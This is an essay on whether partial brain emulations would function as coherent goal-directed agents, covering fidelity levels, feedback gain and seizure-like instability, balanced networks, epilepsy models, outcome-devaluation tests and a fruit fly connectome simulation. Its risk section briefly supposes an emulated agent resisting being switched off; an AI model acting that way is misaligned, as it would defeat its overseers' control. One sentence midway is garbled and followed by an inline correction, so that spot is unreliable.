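# Would Partial Brain Emulations Be Coherent Goal-Directed Agents?

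## Partial brain emulations and what would make one an agent

Brain emulation is a proposed way to copy a brain's workings into a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its cells and their connections from the images, set the numbers that govern how each part responds, and run the result as a program, probably with a simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gave an early, detailed account of the idea. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that in 2005 there was no computational model of even a worm, but that twenty years later researchers had reconstructed insect brains and built a variety of prototype models.

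A project to copy a human brain would probably spend years with only a partial emulation, a model that reproduces some of the brain's workings and lacks or distorts others. Some people who worry about advanced AI think partial emulations could be worse than either outright failures or finished copies, in part because they might combine human ability with motives that are no longer human. This particular worry assumes that the ability survives the damage. It may not, since it isn't obvious that a model that gets ninety per cent of the brain right would work at all.

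### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that mimics the internal causal dynamics producing those results, at some chosen level of description. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) illustrates the difference with weather forecasting. One model might predict tomorrow's temperature statistically from the temperatures of previous days, while another might compute the movement of the air. Both may predict tomorrow's temperature correctly, but the second should be more accurate in conditions it wasn't fitted to.

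The distinction also has a mathematical form. Let a system have a state *x* that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let it produce outputs *O* by a rule *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with state *X*, update rule *F* and output rule *G*, simulates the original if, when started in nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if *F* = *f* as well, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A table of someone's past answers might match the outputs for a while, but it would not share *f*, so its next answer might not match.

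Building an emulation starts with preserving the brain, cutting it into pieces and imaging them. Most experts at the Oxford workshop thought the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Software then traces each neuron through the images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another) and sorts the cells into types. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. Images of preserved tissue mainly show shape, and do not directly show properties such as how readily a cell fires. Linssen and Koene explain that these values have to come from known relations between structure and function, from extra scans that stain for particular molecules, or from fitting the model until it performs well.

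A computer runs the model in small time steps. A simulated body turns the output of the motor neurons into movement, and a simulated environment sends the resulting sights and touches back to the model's senses. Engineers call this a closed loop because what the model does changes what it senses next.

Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that brain emulation can work without anyone understanding how a brain produces intelligence. The builders need an inventory of low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and the behaviour should then emerge. But if the inventory is incomplete, engineers who do not know what a missing part contributes cannot predict what its absence will do.

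### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which one could model a brain, from the coarsest to the finest.

| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level representations and operations on them, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole areas as modules, with wiring typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
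| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual firing and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and states of modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
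| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. The neuroscientist John Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual's brain, but that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, internal signalling chemicals and random synaptic transmission contribute to computation.

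All of these guesses assume what physicists call scale separation. In a computer, the logical operations and the currents in the circuits lie on such different scales that one can reproduce the logic and ignore the currents. A turbulent fluid has no such gap, so a model that leaves out the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one usable gap between atoms and behaviour, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without one.

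Even with a usable gap, no emulation will copy a brain exactly. Small errors could matter because the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two nearly identical copies are doing quite different things. Three neurons are enough to produce such dynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that the brain is also noisy, and that the noise does not prevent meaningful brain states from evolving. An emulation therefore does not need to follow the exact course the original would have taken. If its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behavior will be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

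This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the slightest error ruins a copy, but it applies most readily to errors that behave like noise, which pushes up about as often as down and is more or less independent at each synapse. Errors of scanning and modelling can all lean the same way. Suppose that a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs. If each input has an independent random error of typical size σ, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about σ√10,000, or 100σ. If each input has the same bias *b*, nothing cancels and the total is off by 10,000*b*. A bias only a tenth as large as the noise, *b* = σ/10, therefore shifts the total by 1,000σ, ten times as far as the noise does, although every input looks fine when checked alone. The argument does not apply at all to things that the model leaves out, such as a brain region, because such an omission is not a small error.

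Fidelity, meaning how closely a model matches its original, has several dimensions. A model can have accurate wiring but no chemistry, or accurate neurons but only half the synapses. Linssen and Koene describe fidelity as a large set of interacting design choices, many of them matters of degree, such as how many compartments to divide a neuron into, how many bits to give each number, and how short to make the time step. They see no way to tell in advance whether doubling the compartments would help more than adding numerical precision. The McGovern Institute, a neuroscience institute at MIT, quotes a researcher as saying that there is no scientific consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be.

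Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success for brain emulation distinguish brain activity from behaviour. A "functional" emulation produces basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of wakefulness. A "species generic" emulation produces the full range of behaviour and learning of its species. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other. A model might reach the functional level, with activity that looks convincingly like wakefulness, without doing anything that counts as action. It might also be a competent agent without reaching the individual level.

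### How a copy can fall short

Sandberg and Bostrom use "partial brain emulation" to mean a model of a subsystem or a small volume of brain. In the wider sense used here, a copy can be partial in at least six ways, and most real attempts would combine several.

An emulation's settings may be wrong, because its builders will have estimated most of the neurons' thresholds, response speeds and synapse strengths instead of measuring them. Some connections may also be missing. When researchers reconstructed the brain of a fruit fly larva, manual proofreading suggested that the reconstruction had omitted some synapses. Linssen and Koene point out that such omissions in a human copy could erase or distort memories, so that the person would seem to have retrograde amnesia (loss of memories from before an injury). Whole regions may be missing too, either because the scan failed there or because someone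 decided that intelligence depends on the cortex and left the other regions for later.

Missing chemistry is harder to see in a scan. Besides the fast signals that pass from one neuron to the next, brains use neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond. A plain spiking model includes the connections between neurons and the spikes they send, but may leave out neuromodulators entirely. Small chemical differences can matter to thinking. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have associated the variant with better working memory.

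A partial emulation may also lack the ability to learn. Synapses in a living brain keep changing, a capacity called plasticity, and a model with frozen synapses might act for a time on what the original knew but learn nothing new. Some researchers would still call such a model an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* notes that the minimum standard in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* does not seem to include any modelling of plasticity. Finally, developers who cannot measure some component may use machine learning to train a substitute, which could restore the component's function without reproducing how the brain performs it.

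### Why people disagree about half-finished copies

That essay, published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, sets out the case against partial success. It describes a "knee curve" of benefit to humanity plotted against progress towards a complete human emulation. The curve starts at zero, falls below it once research begins to recover useful pieces of the brain's machinery, stays low through most of the range, and climbs steeply only near the end, where the copy is practically a human being. The essay places the harmful range anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems solved, though these percentages are illustrative and nobody has measured them.

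The main concern in the essay is that AI developers would take partial results, such as an accurate model of a single neuron or a method for copying a patch of cortex, and build them into other systems. The essay counts a program as a partial emulation if it captures something that makes brains powerful, even if it cannot speak, think or learn. Such a program need not be an agent to contribute to harm in this way, and most of the harm on this curve does not come from emulations that act.

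But the essay also makes a more direct claim, that a copy lacking certain features of the brain would not have humane values and would be unsafe even to run. Agency does matter to this claim, which rests on the judgement that researchers could get humanness or effectiveness without the other. The same essay acknowledges that deleting kinds of cells, circuits or regions would often seriously damage the mind. It does not say how often, though the claim depends a good deal on this.

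Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of emulation. A high-fidelity emulation keeps the knowledge, skills and values of the original. A "distorted emulation", the feared case, has dispositions that are in some ways markedly non-human but can still do most of the same intellectual work. A generic emulation is more like an infant, without the adult's memories but able to learn. This classification of possible results gives no reason to think that scanning errors would tend to produce a distorted emulation rather than a useless one.

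Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, imagines a perfect emulation of one clever and kind person, stored in a file that nobody understands. If someone changes some of its bits at random and runs it, "it mostly just breaks". If real emulations were like that, an almost-right copy would usually be useless. The thought experiment is limited evidence, though, because Byrnes assumes the fragility. Byrnes rather wishes it were realistic, since nobody could then tinker with the copy to make it more powerful, but expects any real emulations to come from people who have worked out what the parts do. Random changes are also a poor model of the errors a real project would make. A missing neuromodulator would be missing everywhere in the brain, and its effects need not resemble those of scattered corruption.

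Sandberg's comparison seems to me-free eyes the more useful one.

[Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read "Sandberg's comparison is the more useful one."]

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Sandberg is worried there about the copies' welfare, not about anyone's safety. But unlike file corruption, brain damage comes in different kinds. Some injuries leave people unable to begin an action, while others leave them fluent and energetic but changed in character. An early emulation could presumably resemble either, depending on what its builders got wrong.

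Even a coherent emulation might not matter much. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. A commenter on the net-harm essay argues that a low-fidelity emulation would be a concern only if it could make original discoveries, because language models already apply existing knowledge very well.

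### What might happen when someone switches it on

A partial emulation might be inert, producing little or no activity or action of its own. It might have runaway activity, as in a seizure, with firing that sustains or amplifies itself regardless of input. It might be incoherent, meaning that it is active and responsive but its actions do not together pursue any outcome. It might be coherent but weak, like an animal that seeks food competently but can do little else. Or it might be coherent and capable, able to pursue outcomes through long and unfamiliar tasks.

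Only a coherent and capable emulation could be dangerous in the way the direct claim requires. To do great harm by pursuing its own aims, a system has to settle on an outcome, keep pursuing it, and get around people who want to stop it. An inert model does nothing, and a model in seizure produces signals unrelated to the world. An incoherent model could still hurt somebody if its owners connected it to heavy machinery, but so could any faulty controller, and it would not plan to resist being switched off. A weak agent might resist being switched off, but it would probably fail.

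One can write the risk as a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(stable) × P(coherent | stable) × P(capable | coherent) × P(harmful aims | capable)

Here "stable" means neither inert nor runaway, and each term is conditional on the earlier ones. Arguments about whether a copy would keep human values concern only the last term. If the other three were each one half, the risk would be one eighth of the last term. Nobody knows the true figures, and they will change as developers throw away the copies that fall silent and keep adjusting the rest.

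### How to tell whether it is an agent

A goal-directed agent reaches an outcome from varied starting points, uses feedback to correct itself, and changes course when the outcome loses its value. This definition suggests experiments with an emulated rat in a simulated maze. Researchers could start the rat in different corners and see whether it reaches the same food by different routes, or push it off course halfway and see whether it compensates. They could also block its usual path and see whether it keeps trying and finds another way or just repeats the movement that used to work.

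These tests are necessary but a little too easy, because a thermostat passes them. It brings a room to the same temperature from many starting points, corrects for an open window, and keeps going for as long as it takes. Psychologists who study animal learning use a stricter test called outcome devaluation, which Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues developed into a standard tool.

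In a classic version, which Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made one of the foods unattractive by following it with an injection that caused nausea. When they gave the lever back, pressing it no longer delivered food. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the other food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference.

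The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat cannot discover by trial that pressing now leads to something nasty. The rat learned separately that pressing produces this food and that this food is no longer worth having, and it has to combine the two to press less. In psychology, a habit is a direct link from the sight of the lever to the press. Past rewards strengthen the link, but it contains no information about what the reward was, so an animal running on habit carries on pressing. Adams found in 1982 that rats do this after long training, so the test can distinguish two kinds of control within one animal.

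Dickinson and Balleine combine devaluation with a test of whether the animal knows what its action causes. The experimenter delivers the food just as often when the rat does not press the lever as when it does. A rat that presses in order to get food should then press less, because pressing no longer affects how much food it gets.

An emulation could in principle take the same tests, but some defects would interfere with them. A copy with frozen synapses could not learn to press a lever or to dislike a food, so experimenters would have to train the living rat and devalue the food before the scan, then run only the final test on the emulation. A copy without the chemistry of hunger and nausea might keep pressing even if its knowledge of the lever is intact, because nothing in the model can make food less attractive. To tell these failures apart, experimenters would need to compare the copy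 with an undamaged animal, and ideally with several copies that have different defects.

An emulation that failed the devaluation test would not necessarily be helpless. People do a great deal by habit, some of it highly skilled, and an emulation with only habits might perform long routines very well as long as they still produced the same results.

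## Why a miscalibrated brain simulation falls silent or fires without limit

An emulated rat cannot take a devaluation test if its neurons are all silent or all firing together. Settings that are only slightly wrong could produce either result, because neurons in the cortex get most of their input from other neurons in the cortex, so an error in how strongly they drive one another feeds back and compounds. The worry that early emulations would be stuck in something like a seizure comes from this feedback.

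### The arithmetic of feedback

Take a large population of neurons with an average firing rate *r*. It receives an input *I* from outside, and each unit of its own firing returns *w* further units of input through its internal connections. The steady rate satisfies r = I + wr, which rearranges to

r = I / (1 − w)

The factor 1/(1 − w) is the gain, the amount of firing that the population produces per unit of outside input. One can also follow the signal round by round. An input *I* causes firing of *I*, which returns as *wI*, then as *w*²*I*, and so on. If *w* is one half, the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. If *w* is greater than 1, each return is larger than the last and the sum has no limit. (The formula then gives a negative rate, which only means that no steady rate exists.)

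The net feedback *w* is excitation (the signals that make neurons fire) minus inhibition (the signals that stop them). Suppose each unit of firing returns 5 units of excitation and 4.5 of inhibition.

| Inhibition | Net feedback w | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (correct) | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4.05 (10% too weak) | 0.95 | 20 |
| 3.96 (12% too weak) | 1.04 | None, because firing keeps growing |
| 4.95 (10% too strong) | 0.05 | About 1 |

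With inhibition 12% too weak, each round of firing is 4% larger than the one before, so firing doubles about every 18 rounds, or in less than a fifth of a second if a round takes ten milliseconds. With inhibition 10% too weak, firing stays bounded, but the population is ten times too sensitive. It is also slow to settle after a change, because settling time grows in proportion to the gain.

The damage comes from errors that affect excitatory and inhibitory synapses unequally. If every synapse is 10% too strong, *w* rises only from 0.5 to 0.55 and the gain from 2 to 2.2. If only the excitatory synapses are 10% too strong, *w* reaches 1. Such unequal errors are quite plausible in a scan, because inhibitory synapses tend to be less conspicuous under an electron microscope and tracing software could easily miss more of them.

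Too much inhibition weakens the response in this model but never stops it. The model can fall silent only if its neurons have a threshold, a level of input below which they do not fire. With a threshold θ, the rate is (I − θ)/(1 − w) when *I* exceeds θ, and zero otherwise. If *I* is 10, θ is 8 and *w* is 0.5, the rate is 4. If the builders set the background input 20% too low, *I* is 8 and nothing fires. A partial emulation could easily have this fault, because much of a region's background input comes from other regions and the senses, both of which the emulation may lack.

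A model that is silent at rest isn't necessarily broken. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified simulation of an entire fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. The model had no background activity, so it would have done nothing without input, but driving about 20 sugar-sensing neurons made about 0.3% of its neurons fire.

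### Saturation and delay

The formula doesn't account for two features of a brain: a neuron's output stops being proportional to its input once the input is large enough, and inhibition lags behind excitation.

After each spike, a neuron cannot fire again for a short time. In the fly model this pause lasts 2.2 milliseconds, which caps a neuron at about 450 spikes a second. Runaway firing therefore rises to a plateau and stays there. The cap also allows a network to have both a low and a high steady rate under the same input. A brief increase in input may then move the network from the low rate to the high one, where it stays after the input returns to its original level.

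The standard equations for this behaviour come from Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan, who modelled one excitatory and one inhibitory population in the early 1970s. Each population moves at its own speed towards a level set by a curved function of its total input. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, 2026) credit these equations with capturing multiple stable states, oscillations and the spread of activity, but add that the parameters correspond only indirectly to anything measurable in a cell.

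Delay can destabilise a network in which every connection has the right strength. Let *E* be the excitatory rate and *N* the inhibitory rate, and let *N* follow *E* with a lag:

τ_E dE/dt = −E + 5E − 4.5N + I

τ_N dN/dt = −N + E

The steady state is the same as before, with *E* equal to 2*I*. But small disturbances die out only if 4/τ_E − 1/τ_N is negative, meaning τ_N is less than a quarter of τ_E. If the excitatory population responds over 20 milliseconds, the inhibitory one has to respond in under 5. If it is slower, firing oscillates more and more widely until it hits the ceiling. In real cortex, inhibitory neurons also inhibit one another, which speeds up their response and makes the requirement less strict. Even so, an emulation's builders have to get the timing right as well as the strengths.

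### Why strong connections can make a network safer

The values 5 and 4.5 put the example close to runaway activity. A network with excitation of 5 and inhibition of 15 is much further from it, with a *w* of −10 and a gain of 1/11, or 0.091. Weakening inhibition by 10% raises the gain to only 0.105, and the network would have to lose 73% of its inhibition before it ran away.

Such a network can still fire at ordinary rates if its outside input is strong. With an input of 11, it fires at a rate of 1. Its neurons then receive 16 units of excitation, 11 from outside and 5 from one another, and 15 units of inhibition. The network is robust even though excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. Near-cancellation in real cortex, usually called excitation-inhibition balance, therefore does not show that the cortex is close to a seizure.

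Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky developed a theory of this condition in 1996 and 1998, using large networks of simple on-off neurons with sparse, random connections. Each neuron receives *K* connections, each with a strength proportional to 1/√K. Total excitation and total inhibition are then both proportional to √K, while their random fluctuations stay about the same size however large *K* is. With 10,000 connections, each total is roughly a hundred times the size of the fluctuations. If excitation slightly exceeds inhibition, all the neurons fire more, including the inhibitory ones, and the extra inhibition cancels the excess. The average input settles just below the firing threshold, and a neuron fires when a fluctuation carries it over, so activity is irregular, much like that of living cortex.

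According to *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013), the balanced state arises naturally and robustly in large networks if the strengths and numbers of excitatory and inhibitory synapses scale appropriately with each other. Later work found much the same in networks of more realistic spiking neurons. This is probably the best reason to doubt that an imperfect emulation would have a seizure by default, because its stability would depend on averages over thousands of connections rather than on each connection being right. But a scan that loses far more inhibitory than excitatory synapses changes those averages. The theory also describes randomly wired networks, and a tightly connected cluster in a real brain could be much closer to instability than the network around it.

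Individual spikes may not be reproducible even when the average firing rate is steady. In *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, Monteforte and Wolf (2010) simulated large balanced networks and found that they were chaotic, and more so when they included excitatory as well as inhibitory neurons. An engineer who checks only the average rate could not tell whether a copy's firing patterns still carry any useful information.

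### What happens when experimenters weaken inhibition

Experiments can test how close real cortex is to runaway activity. In *Horizontal spread of synchronized activity in neocortex*, Chagnac-Amitai and Connors (1989) stimulated slices of rat sensory cortex and recorded the response with a row of electrodes. They then added small amounts of bicuculline, a drug that blocks the receptors for GABA, the cortex's main inhibitory transmitter. In untreated slices, the response stayed within a narrow vertical strip. At doses that they expected to weaken inhibition by no more than 10 to 20%, it spread about twice as far. Seizure-like events appeared at doses between 0.4 and 1.0 micromolar, which overlap with the doses that widened the response.

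These synchronised discharges varied in size at the same recording site, sometimes failed to travel past particular places, and sometimes reversed direction. The inhibitory signals in single cells were often about as large as in untreated cortex, so such discharges can evidently begin while inhibition is mostly intact.

The result gives the feedback argument some support, although its resemblance to the 10% and 12% in the worked example is a coincidence. The 10 to 20% figure was an expectation based on dose. A slice's margin may also differ from a whole brain's, because the slice has lost its connections to the rest of the brain.

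Other parts of the cortex seem to tolerate a larger loss of inhibition. *Background Synaptic Activity in Rat Entorhinal Cortex* reports that bicuculline cut background inhibition in one layer to about 45% of its normal level, and the ratio of inhibition to excitation fell by around half. Inhibition still outweighed excitation, and synchronised events appeared late. An emulation with the same error everywhere would presumably fail first in the regions that tolerate it least.

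At higher doses, the discharges no longer depend on what triggered them. *Intra- and Interhemispheric Propagation of Electrophysiological Synchronous Activity* describes slices of cortex from young mice in ten micromolar bicuculline, where large all-or-nothing discharges occurred both spontaneously and in response to stimulation. The two kinds looked very similar, and within a slice their size and shape did not change over recordings as long as two hours. Living animals show the same kind of synchrony. *Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement* reports that when researchers injected bicuculline into the motor cortex of rat pups, all the neurons there began to burst together every 300 to 400 milliseconds.

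Strengthening inhibition has the opposite effect. Cultured cortex alternates between bursts of activity and silence. *Zolpidem Activation of Alpha 1-Containing GABAA Receptors* reports that a drug that activates GABA receptors reduced firing mainly by making the silences much longer. Brown University's *Brain Electrical Rhythms* reports that too much inhibition in a whole brain may lead to loss of consciousness, coma or death.

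Inhibition does not always suppress activity, however. The review *Anterior Cingulate epilepsy* describes slices in which researchers had used another drug to provoke long seizure-like events. Blocking the GABA receptors replaced those events with repeated synchronised discharges. GABA may have been helping to synchronise the neurons, perhaps because the voltage at which its effect reverses had shifted, or because potassium had built up outside the cells. A model that stores inhibition as a fixed negative number leaves out this possibility.

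### Healthy and seizing models with the same wiring

In 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues at the Blue Brain Project published a reconstruction of a small piece of young rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. When they varied the simulated calcium level outside the cells, the activity switched sharply between a synchronous regime, in which neurons across the tissue fired together, and an asynchronous one, in which they fired more independently. Calcium affects how readily synapses release their transmitter, and some kinds of connection are more sensitive to it than others. The wiring was the same in both regimes, so someone emulating a brain could copy every connection correctly and still get the wrong kind of activity because of one chemical setting.

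In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation of this general sort on a Chinese supercomputer, with 86 billion neurons (as many as a human brain) and 100 trillion synapses. They simulated a "normal" and an "epilepsy" condition. In the normal condition, firing was steady over time. In the epilepsy condition, excitatory neurons fired in irregular clusters, and inhibitory neurons followed them less closely.

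A human-scale model can run without falling silent or seizing, even though its builders never measured most of its settings. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small block of tissue and the connections between blocks, then drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. This supports the view that stability depends mostly on averages, but it is weak evidence about how large an error the model would tolerate, because the comparison consists of two plots of 5,638 neurons from one sensory area, about one neuron in 15 million. The model also has no plasticity, and its builders tested firing patterns and computing speed, not behaviour.

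Viktor Jirsa, Huifang Wang and colleagues at Aix-Marseille University developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a model that simulates seizures in an individual's brain and is meant to help surgeons decide what to remove. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, a recent review, explains the procedure. One kind of MRI scan divides the patient's brain into regions and another estimates the connections between them. Each region gets a small set of equations that can switch between normal and seizing activity. Statistical fitting adjusts those equations until the model reproduces seizures recorded by electrodes inside the patient's brain. The fitted model shows which regions are most prone to start a seizure.

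In a retrospective test on 53 patients, about six in ten of the regions the model picked out were ones that clinicians had also identified (a precision of 0.6). Among the 25 patients who had surgery, surgeons had left in place an average of 2.8% of the regions the model picked out in those whose seizures stopped, compared with 40.7% in those whose seizures continued. These figures suggest that the model finds something real, but they come from a small group of patients whose outcomes were already known. The true source of a real patient's seizures is also not known for certain, so Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, built 30 virtual patients from the data of 30 real ones to test methods of locating the source.

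The EPINOV trial is testing whether the model improves surgery. Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using Virtual Epileptic Patient software VEP*, a trial listing, describes a design in which 356 patients are randomised to two groups and the surgical team uses the software in one of them. The Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023) reports that by November 2023 the project had enrolled all 356 patients and produced 166 personalised reports. The trial has not yet reported whether patients do better. The most recent account, *EPINOV Clinical Trial* from EBRAINS, a European provider of brain-modelling tools, describes two case studies from a December 2025 session and gives late 2026 as the expected end of evaluation, with analysis to follow.

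Even a good result would tell us only a little about emulations. The modellers gave every region equations that can produce seizures, so we learn nothing new when the model seizes. More relevant to emulations, they can represent a patient's seizures by making some regions more excitable than others. One badly calibrated region in an emulation might likewise seize while the rest ran normally, at least until the activity spread.

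### What people can do during a seizure

During focal seizures, which stay in one part of the brain, people sometimes keep behaving in fairly organised ways. Some remain fully aware. Others stop responding normally and show automatisms, repetitive or semi-purposeful actions that they usually don't remember afterwards. Common ones include smacking the lips, chewing, fumbling with clothes and repeating a phrase. Some people walk about or carry on with what they were doing, such as washing up. The seizure usually lasts a minute or two, though confusion can last longer.

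Lip-smacking and fumbling pass none of the tests of agency, because they do not reach any outcome. Someone who walks around a chair passes one, because they use their senses to correct their path. Continuing to wash the dishes looks more like a habit than an attempt to get clean plates. A devaluation test could in principle distinguish habit from goal-directed action, but there is hardly time to run one during a seizure.

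The hardest case to dismiss is one that the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described in 1888. A doctor with epilepsy was about to examine a boy's chest when a seizure began. He later found that he had completed the examination, written down a diagnosis of pneumonia at the base of the left lung and sent the boy to bed, but he remembered none of it. A second examination led to the same diagnosis. This was skilled, goal-directed behaviour, and it seems to have depended on information gathered during the seizure. But it was also a highly practised routine that he had started beforehand, and most of his brain was presumably not seizing. The case shows that a brain can do competent work despite a local seizure, but it gives no reason to think that the seizing tissue contributed anything.

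Seizures rarely produce directed violence. In 1981 Antonio Delgado-Escueta and colleagues published a study of video recordings of 19 people suspected of aggression during seizures, chosen from about 5,400 patients. The aggressive acts in the recordings were brief, simple and stereotyped, and were not part of a sequence of purposeful movements. If runaway activity spread through a whole emulation, as in a generalised convulsion, even automatisms would be unlikely.

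### Turning down the gain

If an emulation has a seizure, the obvious response is to reduce the gain. Suppose the scan missed 12% of the inhibitory synapses throughout the brain. Multiplying the strength of the remaining ones by 1.14 brings average inhibition back to about 4.5 and the gain back to about 2. The builders can do this without knowing which synapses are missing, as long as they know roughly how active the living brain was and have a few numbers to adjust.

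This reply also works for more complicated networks. With many neurons, *w* becomes a table of connection strengths, *W*. Certain patterns of activity keep their shape when they pass through these connections, and each grows or shrinks by a factor called an eigenvalue. In the simple model without delays, firing runs away if any of these factors is greater than 1. (If a factor is a complex number, only its real part counts.) Multiplying every connection by the same number *g* multiplies all the factors by *g*, so a small enough *g* always stops the runaway firing. Separate controls for excitation and inhibition give the builders more room to adjust the network. Living neurons make comparable adjustments on their own.

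Global adjustments do much less for errors that differ from place to place. Suppose inhibition is 12% too weak in one region and 12% too strong in another. Raising all inhibition by 14% brings the first region back to a gain of about 2 but leaves the second with a gain of about 0.6, less than a third of the correct value. Neither region seizes now, and the emulation's average firing may look healthy, but signals that pass through the second region arrive much too weak. Separate controls for each region or cell type would help, as long as the builders had recordings they could use to set the targets.

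A network can also be stable because it barely computes. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure how fast their chip could run the fly brain at higher levels of activity. To rule out runaway excitation, they scaled the connections down until an incoming spike had almost no influence on whether a neuron fired, then made the neurons fire at random, at up to 40 spikes a second. This was a sensible way to test a chip, but the model could no longer respond usefully to sugar, even though every connection was in place and every neuron was active.

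An agent needs some stability because its actions have to depend on what it senses. A network that fires the same way whatever happens cannot correct a mistake or respond when food moves. The case of Jackson's doctor suggests that this requirement applies only to the parts of the brain producing the behavior, and those parts need not be perfectly calibrated. Builders can tune gains and discard failed copies, so seizures are unlikely to protect against dangerous emulations for long.

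Tuning the gains makes the copy more likely to be stable, but it does not supply the patterns of connection that link a smell to a memory of food and then to a movement. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's randomly wired networks had no goals, even though they settled at moderate rates and fired as irregularly as living cortex.

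## What a wiring diagram does when run without training

Randomly wired networks can be stable, so a brain's purposeful behavior presumably comes from the particular pattern of its connections. One way to test how much that pattern can do alone is to simulate a complete connectome with identical neurons and no fitted parameters. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a simulation of a fruit fly, with the network connected to a simulated body. It is the closest existing test of whether a copy with good wiring and little else can act.

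The wiring comes from a single adult female. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps her brain together with her ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, so modellers can trace a signal from the antennae to the neurons that move the legs.

### 172,433 identical neurons

The model contains 172,433 neurons and 11.75 million connections, which together have 35.7 million synapses. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest models that produce spikes. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and starts again from rest. Two equations describe this:

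τ_m dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τ_s dg/dt = −g

The voltage *v* rests at v₀ = −52 millivolts. The variable *g* is recent input from other neurons. It fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ_s), while the voltage leaks over about 20 (τ_m). At −45 millivolts the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52, and further input has no effect for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches each partner 1.8 milliseconds later and changes that partner's *g* by

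Δg = s × n × 0.275 mV

where *n* is the number of synapses in the connection and *s* is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. Because *g* fades quickly and the voltage responds slowly, a sudden jump in *g* raises the voltage by at most about 16% of the jump. One synapse therefore contributes about 0.04 millivolts, and a resting neuron needs about 160 excitatory synapses active at once to climb the 7 millivolts to its threshold.

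The synapse counts and signs come from the microscope images. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and the model treats acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. It also treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation. The model has no electrical junctions between cells and no neuromodulation. It also has no spontaneous firing, so the network is silent until something stimulates it.

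Minnick and colleagues tuned none of these settings, but Shiu, Sterne and colleagues had already tuned one of them in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They chose 0.275 millivolts so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding neuron, MN9, to about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The other values came from earlier models and recordings of flies.

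### What the same settings did in a brain without a body

Shiu and colleagues had used these settings to simulate 127,400 neurons of a different fly's brain, without a nerve cord or a body. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in 1 of 100 simulations.

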